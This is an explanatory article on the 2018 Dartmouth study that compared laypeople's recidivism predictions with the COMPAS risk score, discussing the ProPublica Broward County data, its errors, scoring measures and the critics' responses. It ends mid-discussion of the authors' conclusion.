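# Lay predictions of recidivism compared with the COMPAS risk score: the 2018 Dartmouth study and the debate it started

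## COMPAS, recidivism and the question the study asked

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that courts and corrections departments in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published a study comparing its predictions with those of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants, who were presumed to have no training in criminal justice, read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. According to the university's announcement, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled predictions were right in 67 percent of cases and COMPAS in 65.2 percent,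 a statistical tie. A model that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions did about as well.

The result led to hundreds of news stories, according to Dartmouth College's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral*. Other researchers also responded, and some of them reproduced the tie and then found conditions under which it disappears.

### Risk assessment instruments and COMPAS

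Recidivism means reoffending. Researchers cannot observe every crime, so studies count recorded events, most often new arrests within a fixed period. A risk assessment instrument is a checklist or statistical tool that uses facts about a person to estimate their risk of reoffending. A judge may see the estimate when deciding on bail, which determines whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and again at sentencing. Probation and parole officers use it to decide how closely to supervise someone in the community, and parole boards use it to decide whom to release from prison early.

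An official who assesses risk by simply forming an opinion is using unstructured judgment. With a structured clinical instrument, the assessor works through set items and arrives at a category such as "medium risk", as the philosopher Räz (2022) explains in *Understanding risk with FOTRES*. An actuarial instrument computes a score from items that have a strong statistical link with reoffending, and COMPAS belongs to this tradition.

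Northpointe (now equivant) developed COMPAS in 1998, starting from an older instrument, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which covers ten groups of risk factors. Agencies have used the recidivism prediction part of COMPAS since 2000, and by 2018 they had assessed more than a million people with the program.

A COMPAS assessment takes 10 to 60 minutes and consists of 137 questions about the defendant, including whether their parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. However, equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items play no part in the risk score. The exact formula is a trade secret. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offense within two years, and a separate score for violent offenses. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".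 The scores are deciles, which rank people against one another, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new crime.

COMPAS gives a score, but researchers need a yes-or-no prediction to count right and wrong answers. Dressel and Farid therefore treated any score of 5 or more, which covers the medium and high bands, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. This cutoff is for evaluating the tool, and a judge who receives a COMPAS report sees the score and the band.

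COMPAS remains in use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says in its fiscal year 2025 report that it uses the assessment from intake onward, and that the results influence which programs a person enters and the terms of supervision afterward. California's corrections department has assigned COMPAS scores to prisoners for at least a decade. California agencies reported in 2025 that they had no high-risk automated decision systems, but in 2026 they listed six, including COMPAS, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*.

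National data on the use of risk assessment tools is incomplete. An undated table from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs lists COMPAS in eight states and the District of Columbia. Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming use it in prisons, on probation and on parole, while California, Louisiana and New York have a pretrial version. The LSI-R, another risk assessment tool, appears in more than a dozen states. The table has no data for Florida, where the defendants in the 2018 study came from.

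COMPAS enters sentencing less directly, through the presentence report, a background report that judges commonly read before they pass sentence. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, the trial court accepted a guilty plea and ordered a presentence investigation, and the resulting report included a COMPAS assessment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, however, described COMPAS as a tool to help the corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. In Michigan, judges and lawyers see COMPAS in presentence reports often enough that a 2017 manual, available from the State Bar of Michigan, explains how to read it.

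### How to score a prediction

Several measures of predictive success recur throughout the dispute, and they can give conflicting results. In a hypothetical example, a tool sorts 100 people into three risk bands, and a researcher checks two years later who has reoffended.

| Band | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Medium | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Low | 16 | 42 | 58 |
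| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that reoffended, here 40 percent. If we count the medium and high bands as predictions that a person will reoffend, as Dressel and Farid did with COMPAS, the tool is right about the 24 people in those bands who reoffended and the 42 people in the low band who did not. Its accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is therefore 66 percent.

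The 34 mistakes are of two kinds. Eighteen of the 60 people who did not reoffend had received a "yes", a false positive rate of 30 percent. Sixteen of the 40 who did reoffend had received a "no", a false negative rate of 40 percent. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of "yes" predictions that were wrong, which is 18 of 42, or 43 percent. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, although they hurt different people. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would have done no harm, and a false negative may release someone who goes on to hurt a stranger.

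Accuracy also depends on the base rate. Anyone who answered "no" for all 100 people in the table would be right 60 times without knowing anything about them. If only 10 of the 100 had reoffended, the same answers would be right 90 times. The choice of cut affects both accuracy and the kinds of error the tool makes. If only the high band counts as a "yes", accuracy in the table rises from 66 to 68 percent and the false positive rate falls to 10 percent, but the tool now misses 26 of the 40 people who reoffended. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error a court is more concerned to avoid.

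One way around the cut is to ask how well the tool ranks people. Pick one person at random from those who reoffended and one from those who did not. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the tool placed the first person higher, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(reoffender ranked higher) + ½ · P(tie)

The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The reoffender is in the higher band in 1,176 of them, and the two people share a band in 876. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (1,176 + 438) / 2,400, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (Yong, 2018) quotes a statement in which equivant calls 0.70 the "increasingly accepted" standard for well-designed instruments in criminal justice. A tool that meets that standard exactly ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round if none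 are tied.

### People against formulas before 2018

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) write in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the main reason for using these instruments is a belief that they predict reoffending better than unaided human judgment. That belief comes from a debate in psychology much older than COMPAS.

The debate concerns two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the mechanical method, a formula or fixed rule combines the facts, so the same facts always yield the same answer, though a person may still have gathered them, for instance in an interview. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, drew attention to the dispute with a 1954 book. He had found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the methods, and in all but one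 the mechanical method roughly equaled or beat the human judges. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and reported that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior in general and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinical ones. They were substantially more accurate in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47 percent, depending on the analysis). In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate overall. According to an overview from Palo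 Alto University, they were 17 percent more accurate for violent or criminal behavior.

So the advantage was consistent but modest. If the 10 percent is a relative gain, it would raise a forecaster from 60 correct predictions in 100 to 66. A tie between people and a formula in one dataset departs less from this record than the 2018 headlines implied.

The evidence was also weaker for crime than the number of studies suggests. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing systematic reviews of risk judgments and found that none had compared risk assessment tools directly with unstructured judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious methodological flaws. Many had used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for human judgment instead of measuring it. Viljoen's group then made the direct comparison in *Are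 risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), which covers 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted both violent offending and offending of any kind significantly better than the unstructured judgments did, which is firmer support for the old belief than anyone had when Dressel began her work.

### An undergraduate thesis and the replies to it

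Dressel was a Dartmouth student majoring in both computer science and women's, gender and sexuality studies. She became interested in COMPAS after Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) charged in *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, that the tool was biased against Black defendants. In the public debate that followed, people took for granted that an algorithm would at least predict better than a person. Dressel told a reporter, in a January 2018 article preserved in the AI Incident Database, that she had looked for research showing this and could not find any. She and her adviser Farid, a professor of computer science, then asked themselves, "what's the baseline for human prediction?" (quoted in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*).

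In her senior thesis, *Accuracy and Racial Biases of Recidivism Prediction Instruments*, dated 31 May 2017, Dressel noted that there was no contemporary comparison of human and algorithmic predictions of recidivism and set out to provide one. She asked whether COMPAS is more accurate than people and how its racial disparities compare with theirs. She also tested whether feeding human judgments into an algorithm would improve its accuracy. *Science Advances* published the paper that grew out of this work, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, on 17 January 2018, with Dressel as first author.

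The comparison differs from those in Meehl's tradition. Ægisdóttir's team, for example, had compared formulas with mental health practitioners. Dressel and Farid chose people with no presumed expertise and gave them seven facts about each defendant, while the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. A tie therefore counts against the tool more than a tie with experts would, since a court has little reason to pay for a prediction that laypeople can match with less information. The result doesn't show that a judge would match the tool too, because a judge works from a thick file, sees the defendant in court and seldom learns how the prediction turned out. In Dartmouth College's announcement, Dressel said that "the entire use of recidivism prediction instruments in courtrooms" should be called into question, which is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one instrument and the defendants of one Florida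 county.

Both authors of the 2018 study were at Dartmouth, though people sometimes credit it to Stanford University, where researchers wrote two of the main responses. Kirk Bansak reanalyzed the Dartmouth data in *Can Non-Experts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?*, published online in 2018 and in *Political Analysis* in 2019. His conclusion is in the headline of a short Poliscidata digest, *Why Algorithms Still Beat Crowds at Predicting Recidivism*. In the other response, published in 2020, Lin and colleagues repeated the Dartmouth experiment with new participants and extended it to three more datasets. Three of the four researchers were at Stanford, and the fourth, Jennifer Skeem, was at the University of California, Berkeley.

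## The Broward County data and the outcome being predicted

Dressel and Farid took the cases, the COMPAS scores and the record of who reoffended from a file that ProPublica published with its 2016 investigation. Bansak and the 2020 replication used the same file, so any flaw in it affects all three studies.

### How ProPublica built the file

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They requested records from the sheriff's office and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages.

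The scores came without records of who had reoffended, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running up to April 1, 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They used jail and prison records to determine when each person had been locked up. Clerks had sometimes entered a name or birth date wrongly, and when the reporters checked 400 random cases, they found a wrong match in 3.75 percent.

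They then looked for the case behind each score, meaning an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment, and dropped 719 people for whom they found no usable case. Another 756 people, the last by ID number, are also missing from the later files, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, could find no reason for it. The two groups overlap slightly, and 10,331 defendants remained. Finally, they kept only people with two years of follow-up. That left 7,214, of whom 3,251 (45.1 percent) had a new arrest within two years. Dressel and Farid drew their 1,000 defendants at random from this group.

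Some of the facts about the defendants are also slightly wrong. Barenstein points out that ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, when it collected the data, so people appear a year or more older than they were when the county scored them. Other researchers suspected that some criminal records were incomplete, because they found defendants with high COMPAS scores but no prior offenses and a nonviolent current charge. If so, the participants were at a disadvantage, because they saw only what was in the file, while COMPAS scores may have been based on a fuller record.

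### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

"Recidivism" in this file means a new arrest within two years of the COMPAS assessment. ProPublica took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The reporters counted only offenses that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes committed before the assessment. A minor offense that led to a booking counts the same as an armed robbery.

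According to Lin and colleagues, the original study asked participants whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, whereas the data recorded arrests. A man who commits three burglaries and never gets caught has reoffended, but he is listed as a non-reoffender. The difference in wording may not have mattered much. Participants learned after each answer whether it matched the data, so they could adjust to what was counted, and the 2020 replication asked explicitly about rearrest and still found that people did about as well as COMPAS. Regardless of the wording, both studies measured how well people predict arrests.

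Arrest records miss a good deal of crime even when police catch the offender. The file includes only Broward County charges, so a new arrest in the next county does not count, according to the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, which describes the data's origins. Barenstein was unsure how the data treat defendants who left Florida or died, but they would probably appear not to have reoffended. These gaps all cause reoffenders to be recorded as non-reoffenders, while the arrest of an innocent person can cause a non-reoffender to be recorded as a reoffender.

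Policing also distorts the data, because the chance that a crime leads to an arrest depends on where the police are. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this measurement bias, and mentions the Dartmouth study's rearrest label (the recorded outcome used to judge whether a prediction was right) as a further complication in evaluating such tools. The problem is probably worse for some offenses than for others. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but say that arrests for violent crime, unlike drug arrests, may not carry much racial bias. The Dartmouth study's outcome was an arrest for any crime, including drug offenses.

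People in jail have little opportunity to commit crimes outside it, so counting time served toward the two-year follow-up period would make some people look less likely to reoffend than they are. ProPublica largely avoided this problem by including non-reoffenders only if they had spent two full years out of custody. It did not apply the same rule to reoffenders, but Barenstein estimates that fewer than 2 percent of them committed the new offense while still in custody for the old one.

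The second effect is harder to remove, because detention seems to change what people do afterward. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017) compared people detained on misdemeanor charges with similar people who were released, and found that the detained group was more likely to commit future crimes. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, cites two other studies in which detention raised recidivism. Judges may act on COMPAS scores. The economist Bo Cowgill, whose work Barenstein discusses, found in the Broward data that crossing the threshold from one risk band to the next had an appreciable effect on bail. A high score could therefore lengthen a person's time in jail and make a new arrest more likely, and that arrest would count as a correct prediction. The size of this effect in the Broward data is unknown, but it could improve only COMPAS's measured accuracy,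 because courts did not use the survey participants' guesses to set bail.

### What a noisy label does to accuracy

Suppose 60 of 100 defendants commit a new crime and the police arrest 45 of those 60. A forecaster who knew who would offend would answer "yes" 60 times and "no" 40 times. Of those answers, 45 of the "yes" answers and all 40 of the "no" answers would match the arrest records, for an accuracy of 85 percent. If nothing in the case descriptions reveals which offenders will be caught, no person or program using those descriptions can do better on average.

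Noise also narrows the gap between good and bad forecasters. Call a forecaster's accuracy about actual crime *a*, and the share of wrong labels *e*. If the wrong labels fall equally often on correct and incorrect predictions, the accuracy that a researcher measures is

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term counts wrong predictions that are scored as correct because the label is also wrong. In the example, *e* is 0.15, and a forecaster who is right about crime 80 percent of the time scores 71 percent. The true gap between this forecaster and a perfect one is 20 points, but the measured gap is 14. Label errors shrink every difference in accuracy by the factor 1 − 2*e*, so a tool that is really five points more accurate than the participants would appear to be only three and a half points more accurate. A tie on noisy data is therefore weaker evidence of equal skill than a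 tie on clean data.

Nobody knows how much noise the Broward labels contain. Even if every wrong match had flipped a label, a measured accuracy of 65 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of only about 66 percent. Undetected crime could matter far more, but the file has no record of it. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes a critique of the COMPAS data by Michelle Bao and colleagues, including the objection that nobody can correct for the measurement bias because no reliable record of actual offending exists.

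The formula fails when the errors follow a pattern, as they do with uneven policing. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 defendants, 50 of whom reoffend, and police catch 40 of the reoffenders in the first neighborhood but only 20 in the second. A score based only on address then has an AUC of 0.62 for arrest but 0.5, the value for guessing, for reoffending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, make the general point that a model can predict a proxy such as rearrest well without predicting reoffending accurately. In a passage quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), they conclude that it is better in such a case to leave the neighborhood out of the model. The participants never saw an address, but they did see prior offenses, and a prior record also depends partly on how closely the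 police were watching.

### Barenstein's correction

The problems described so far affect almost any study of rearrest. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently of the agency, found a problem that ProPublica itself had introduced.

The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody whom the county scored after April 1, 2014 could have two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept people who had been observed for two years or had reoffended within two years. This rule correctly excluded non-reoffenders scored after April 1, 2014, but it kept reoffenders scored after that date, so all 998 people in the file with later dates were reoffenders. Barenstein shows the effect by quarter. In each quarter up to March 2014, between 35 and 38 percent of the people scored reoffended. The rate was 99 percent in the next quarter and 100 percent after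 that.

The corrected figures below exclude the 998. The "always no" row follows from the base rate. In the COMPAS rows, a score of 5 or above counts as a "yes".

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
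| Share reoffending, medium and high scores | 61% | 52% |
| Share reoffending, low scores | 31% | 24% |

The correction barely changes the accuracy of COMPAS, because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. But it reduces COMPAS's lead over simply predicting that nobody will reoffend. In the original file, COMPAS is correct for 753 more people than that simple rule, a lead of more than ten percentage points. In the corrected file, the lead is 130 people, or two percentage points.

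Barenstein found that COMPAS ranks people as well in the corrected data as in the original, with practically the same curve of error rates across all possible cutoffs. But the cutoff of 5 is a poor choice for the corrected data, because fewer people in it reoffend. Reoffenders begin to outnumber non-reoffenders at a score of a little over 5 in the original file and almost 7 in the corrected one, so a cutoff of about 7 would now give the most correct predictions.

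The participants' accuracy would also change, but the old figure isn't enough to calculate the new one. With fewer reoffenders in the sample, accuracy would rise if participants had been better at recognizing non-reoffenders than reoffenders, and fall if they had been worse. They might also have answered differently, because the feedback they received was on a set of cases with too many reoffenders. With a corrected set, they could have learned to say "yes" less often.

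### The 1,000 defendants

Lin and colleagues give a base rate of 48 percent for the 1,000 defendants Dressel and Farid selected, compared with 45 percent for the whole file of 7,214. The difference could be due to chance, since about one in twenty random samples of that size would differ from the file's rate by three points or more. Both figures use the uncorrected data, which already includes too many reoffenders, and the excess is slightly larger in the sample.

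Always answering "no" would therefore be right 52 percent of the time on the 1,000 cases, 15 points below the participants' pooled accuracy of 67 percent. But about 31 percent of the reoffenders in the full file were included by mistake. If the same holds for the sample, about 147 of its 480 reoffenders should be removed, which would lower the base rate to about 39 percent and raise the accuracy of "always no" to about 61 percent. The participants' lead would then shrink to about 6 points, assuming their accuracy stayed the same. The error has less effect on the finding that the participants and COMPAS were about equally accurate, because both were judged on the same defendants.

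Barenstein thought the mistake might have limited practical importance, and noted that Northpointe had also missed it when using ProPublica's data to defend its product. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who had rebuilt their dataset from ProPublica's original database in 2018, may have avoided the error without pointing it out. A 2022 survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, lists the error among the known defects of the COMPAS data and repeats Bao and colleagues' advice against using the data to demonstrate new fairness methods. ProPublica's file has not changed since 2017, according to the datasheet. Lin and colleagues' replication, published in February 2020, seven months after Barenstein's paper, used the same 1,000 defendants with the same 48 percent base rate.

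## What the participants were shown, and how accurate they were

Dressel and Farid described each of the 1,000 defendants in a short paragraph and had 20 people read it and predict whether the defendant would reoffend. They also published the participants' answers, so other researchers have rerun the experiment and recalculated its results.

### The task

Workers on Mechanical Turk choose tasks from a list. The study's task was titled "Predicting Crime", its description mentioned "a few sentences about an actual person", and its keywords were "survey, research, criminal justice". Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues reported these details in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, a critique published in *Federal Probation* in September 2018. Workers earned $1 for completing the task, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65 percent of the answers right.

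Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, give the fullest outside account of the procedure, because they repeated it before going on to vary it. Participants read about one defendant at a time, always in the same template. Filled in for an invented defendant, it looks like this:

> The defendant is a male aged 24. They have been charged with: Burglary. This crime is classified as a felony. They have been convicted of 3 prior crimes. They have 0 juvenile felony charges and 1 juvenile misdemeanor charges on their record.

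A line below explained what the charge meant. The case description contained seven facts: sex, age, the charge, whether it was a misdemeanor or a felony, the number of prior convictions as an adult, the number of juvenile felony charges, and the number of juvenile misdemeanor charges. Participants then answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" According to Popular Science, they had no instructions on how to interpret the facts.

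After each answer, participants saw whether they had been right and what their accuracy was so far. Holsinger's group objects that this feedback, together with a description limited to relevant facts, gave laypeople help that a judge doesn't get. The 2020 replication by Lin and colleagues later tested this objection. The running score may also have discouraged some participants. Earning the bonus required at least 33 right answers for the 50 defendants, so anyone who had made 18 mistakes could see that they could no longer get it. Mallari's team mentions that Dressel and Farid themselves worried about this loss of motivation.

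The researchers divided the 1,000 defendants into 20 sets of 50 and assigned 20 participants to each set. Each participant judged all 50 defendants in their set, so the 400 participants gave 20,000 answers in total, 20 for each defendant.

To catch people who were clicking without reading, the researchers mixed in three questions that looked like the others but had obvious answers. One told participants that California's nickname is the Golden State and then asked whether California has a nickname. The researchers discarded all data from anyone who answered any of the three incorrectly. Dressel and Farid recruited 462 people for the main version of the experiment and analyzed data from 400, excluding 13 percent. Mallari's group later used the same check in a study with 1,600 usable participants and excluded another 236, also 13 percent.

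Mallari and colleagues expected their own version of the task, which used the same 50 descriptions but gave no feedback, to take 10 minutes, or about 12 seconds per defendant. A COMPAS assessment takes at least 10 minutes for one person.

Dressel and Farid repeated the experiment with the defendant's race added to the opening words of each description, before the sex. The defendants were the same 1,000 people and nothing else in the descriptions changed, but the participants were new. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), which reuses the answers, confirms that each version had its own 400 participants. Any difference in results could therefore come from the race label or from the change of participants.

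Dressel and Farid presumed that their participants had little or no expertise in criminal justice, and Holsinger's group faults them for not asking. A task called "Predicting Crime" might attract people who had studied the subject or worked in it. The critics also suggest that the $5 bonus could have led some participants to search online and learn that age, criminal history and being male predict reoffending. Both things may have happened, but they probably didn't matter much. The case description already drew attention to those facts, few people do research for a task that pays two cents a defendant, and the participants' scores don't suggest much hidden expertise.

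### How individual participants did

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports that the average participant predicted correctly for 62.1 percent of the defendants, and the median participant for 64.0 percent. The median equals 32 correct answers out of 50, one short of the number needed for the bonus, so at least half of the participants did not earn it. The average was still about ten percentage points higher than the score from always answering "no".

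Individual scores ran from 38 to 80 percent. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, takes this range as a warning against relying on any one person's judgment. However, 50 cases are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely. Suppose all 400 participants had exactly the same ability and were each right 62 percent of the time in the long run. The standard deviation of their scores on 50 defendants would still be

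√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. Among 400 such people, the unluckiest would typically score a little over 40 percent and the luckiest a little over 80. Most of the observed spread could therefore be luck, and the participant who scored 80 percent was not necessarily a gifted forecaster.

The average accuracy changed little when Mallari and colleagues repeated the experiment without the race label, using the same defendants and 400 new participants. The new participants averaged 61.7 percent. Mallari and colleagues recalculated the original average from the published answers as 62.3 percent, rather than the 62.1 percent reported in the paper, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

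COMPAS was right about 65.2 percent of the same defendants. The participants' 400 scores were not independent, because 20 people judged each set of 50 defendants and would all tend to do badly if that set contained many hard cases. A test that ignored this would overstate the evidence for a difference between the participants and COMPAS. Dressel and Farid therefore took the median score in each of the 20 sets and compared those medians with COMPAS's accuracy. The medians averaged 62.8 percent, 2.4 points below COMPAS, and a one-sided test gave P = 0.045. If COMPAS were no better than the participants, a lead at least this large would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The difference is significant by the usual standard, though Dressel and Farid describe the participants' accuracy as "just barely" lower.

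### Why voting helped

The 67 percent in the headlines comes from pooling the participants' answers. For each defendant, Dressel and Farid took the majority answer of the 20 participants as a single prediction. These pooled predictions were right for 67.0 percent of defendants in the main version and 66.5 percent in the version that gave the defendant's race.

A majority can be more accurate than its typical member because some mistakes are particular to one person, such as misreading an age, having a fixed idea about burglars, or not paying attention. If these mistakes are unrelated, many participants will seldom make them about the same defendant, and the others can outvote those who do. If twenty people were each right 62 percent of the time and their mistakes were completely independent, their majority would be right about 86 percent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

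The participants fell well short of 86 percent because their mistakes were not independent. All 20 read the same seven facts and apparently drew similar conclusions. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the individual answers and reports that, on average, 80 percent of the participants who judged a defendant agreed with one another.

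At that level of agreement, voting can raise accuracy by about 7 percentage points, as a hypothetical example shows. In the example, 16 participants give one answer and 4 give the other for each of 100 defendants, and the majority is right about 67 of them. A participant chosen at random has a 16 in 20 chance of agreeing with the majority, so they get 53.6 of those 67 right on average. They have a 4 in 20 chance of being right about each of the other 33, which adds 6.6. Their average accuracy is therefore 60.2 percent, close to the 62.1 percent that real participants averaged.

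So voting corrects 13.4 mistakes this person would have made alone and loses 6.6 answers they would have got right, for a net gain of about 7. In the experiment the gain was 5 points, because agreement varied from one defendant to the next. Voting cannot correct the predictions for the 33 defendants whom most participants misjudge. Even with 200 people judging each defendant instead of 20, about 160 would still be wrong about these 33.

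More elaborate ways of combining opinions may not do much better than a simple majority vote. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* cites a comparison of nine rules for group decisions, which found that majority voting performed about as well as more demanding methods such as averaging every member's separate estimates.

The votes can also rank defendants by how many of the 20 participants expected them to reoffend, which allows a comparison by AUC. Bansak gives 0.709 for the participants in both versions, and Tan and colleagues give 0.70 for COMPAS. When equivant responded to the study by pointing out that COMPAS met the 0.70 standard, Dressel and Farid replied that their participants had reached 0.71, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Bansak's main criticism is that the vote shares are overconfident when read as probabilities. Neither simple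 accuracy nor the AUC, which uses only the order of the defendants, would reveal this.

### The pooled vote and COMPAS, defendant by defendant

The participants and COMPAS were nearly equally accurate, but they were not always right about the same people. Dartmouth College reported that their predictions agreed for 69.2 percent of the 1,000 defendants. That figure and the two accuracy rates are enough to calculate how often each was right when the other was wrong.

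Every defendant belongs to one of four groups: both predictions were right, only the pooled prediction was right, only COMPAS was right, or both were wrong. With yes-or-no answers, two forecasters who agree are either both right or both wrong. In percentages, then:

both right + only pooled right = 67.0

both right + only COMPAS right = 65.2

both right + both wrong = 69.2

The four groups add up to 100 percent, so the two in which the predictions disagree, "only pooled right" and "only COMPAS right", make up 100 − 69.2 = 30.8 percent. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that "only pooled right" is larger by 1.8 percentage points, so the two groups are 16.3 and 14.5 percent. The other two percentages can then be calculated from the equations. Tan and colleagues also counted the four groups directly, with slightly different results.

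| | Derived from the published figures | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50.7% | 49.0% |
| Only the pooled prediction right | 16.3% | 15.9% |
| Only COMPAS right | 14.5% | 16.2% |
| Both wrong | 18.5% | 18.9% |

The 1.8-point gap comes entirely from the 308 cases where the pooled prediction and COMPAS disagreed. The pooled prediction was right in 163 of them and COMPAS in 145, a difference of 18. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the difference between heads and tails in 308 tosses has a standard deviation of √308, or about 17.5. A difference of at least 18 in either direction would therefore occur by chance about one time in three. This calculation is McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of predictions about the same cases. The gap would have had to be about twice as large, around 3.5 points, to be significant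 at the usual 5 percent level.

The data give no good reason to think that the pooled participants were more accurate than COMPAS, but they don't prove that the two were equally accurate either. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 percentage points in favor of COMPAS to about 5.2 points in favor of the participants, and a difference at either end might matter to a court.

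A direct count, adding the first two rows, puts the pooled prediction's accuracy at 64.9 percent, slightly below COMPAS at 65.2. Tied votes may explain the change. A strict majority of 20 takes 11 votes, but Tan and colleagues chose a cutoff at which 10 votes for "yes" were enough to predict reoffending. The pooled prediction's lead over COMPAS means very little if the handling of ties can reverse it.

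The table also shows that the participants and COMPAS tended to misjudge the same people. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about 0.33 × 0.348, or 11.5 percent, of the defendants, and they would have agreed on only 55 percent. Both were actually wrong about 18.5 percent. Tan's group looked at who was in each part of the table. When both correctly predicted a new arrest, the defendant was 30 years old on average and had 7.9 prior convictions. When both correctly predicted no arrest, the averages were 41 years and 0.34 prior convictions, so both kinds of defendant were easy to judge. The defendants whom both got wrong looked much like everyone else on paper.

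### The argument over "just barely"

Holsinger and colleagues thought the same figures favored COMPAS. In the subtitle of their critique, they wrote that the study found the algorithm more accurate than humans and "as Good as a Group of 20 Lay Experts". Several of the critics worked for the federal courts' administrative office, others were academics who had spent years on risk assessment, and they say they have no ties to COMPAS or its maker. The phrase "just barely" angered them most in the reporting of the results. They write that COMPAS was more accurate than the individual participants at a statistically significant level, and that "'just barely' lower probably matters" to people whose liberty depends on a prediction.

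They are right that the paper's own test favors COMPAS, which readers who remember only the tie have missed. But the result is borderline, because it is significant only with a one-sided test, which can detect only a COMPAS advantage. A two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, would double the P value to 0.09 and miss the usual threshold. A one-sided test is defensible here because the claim being tested was that the software predicts better than people.

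A small COMPAS advantage over individuals is more believable than the P value alone suggests. The 62.8 percent is an average of medians, which largely disregards the weakest participants. COMPAS was 3.1 points more accurate than the plain average of 62.1 percent. Participants in the repeat by Mallari and colleagues also scored below COMPAS, at 61.7 percent, so the original participants were not just an unlucky group. But the repeat used the same 1,000 defendants, so COMPAS may still have happened to do well on this sample. Errors in the arrest records also shrink measured differences, so the real gap may be somewhat wider.

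The dispute is partly about whether to compare COMPAS with individual participants or with the pooled votes of 20. One judge usually decides a case, so the comparison with individuals is closer to the choice a court faces, even though the participants were not judges. COMPAS probably does better than the individuals, by two or three defendants in a hundred. Holsinger's group thinks this gain is worth having, and it might be for a cheap and quick tool. But it is a small gain over a stranger's 12-second judgment for an assessment that can take an hour and 137 questions.

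### The authors' conclusion and the headlines

Dressel and Farid write in their abstract that COMPAS is "no more accurate or fair" than people with little or no expertise. They also draw a much broader conclusion, that the results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction." Bansak quotes this sentence and finds it difficult to accept.

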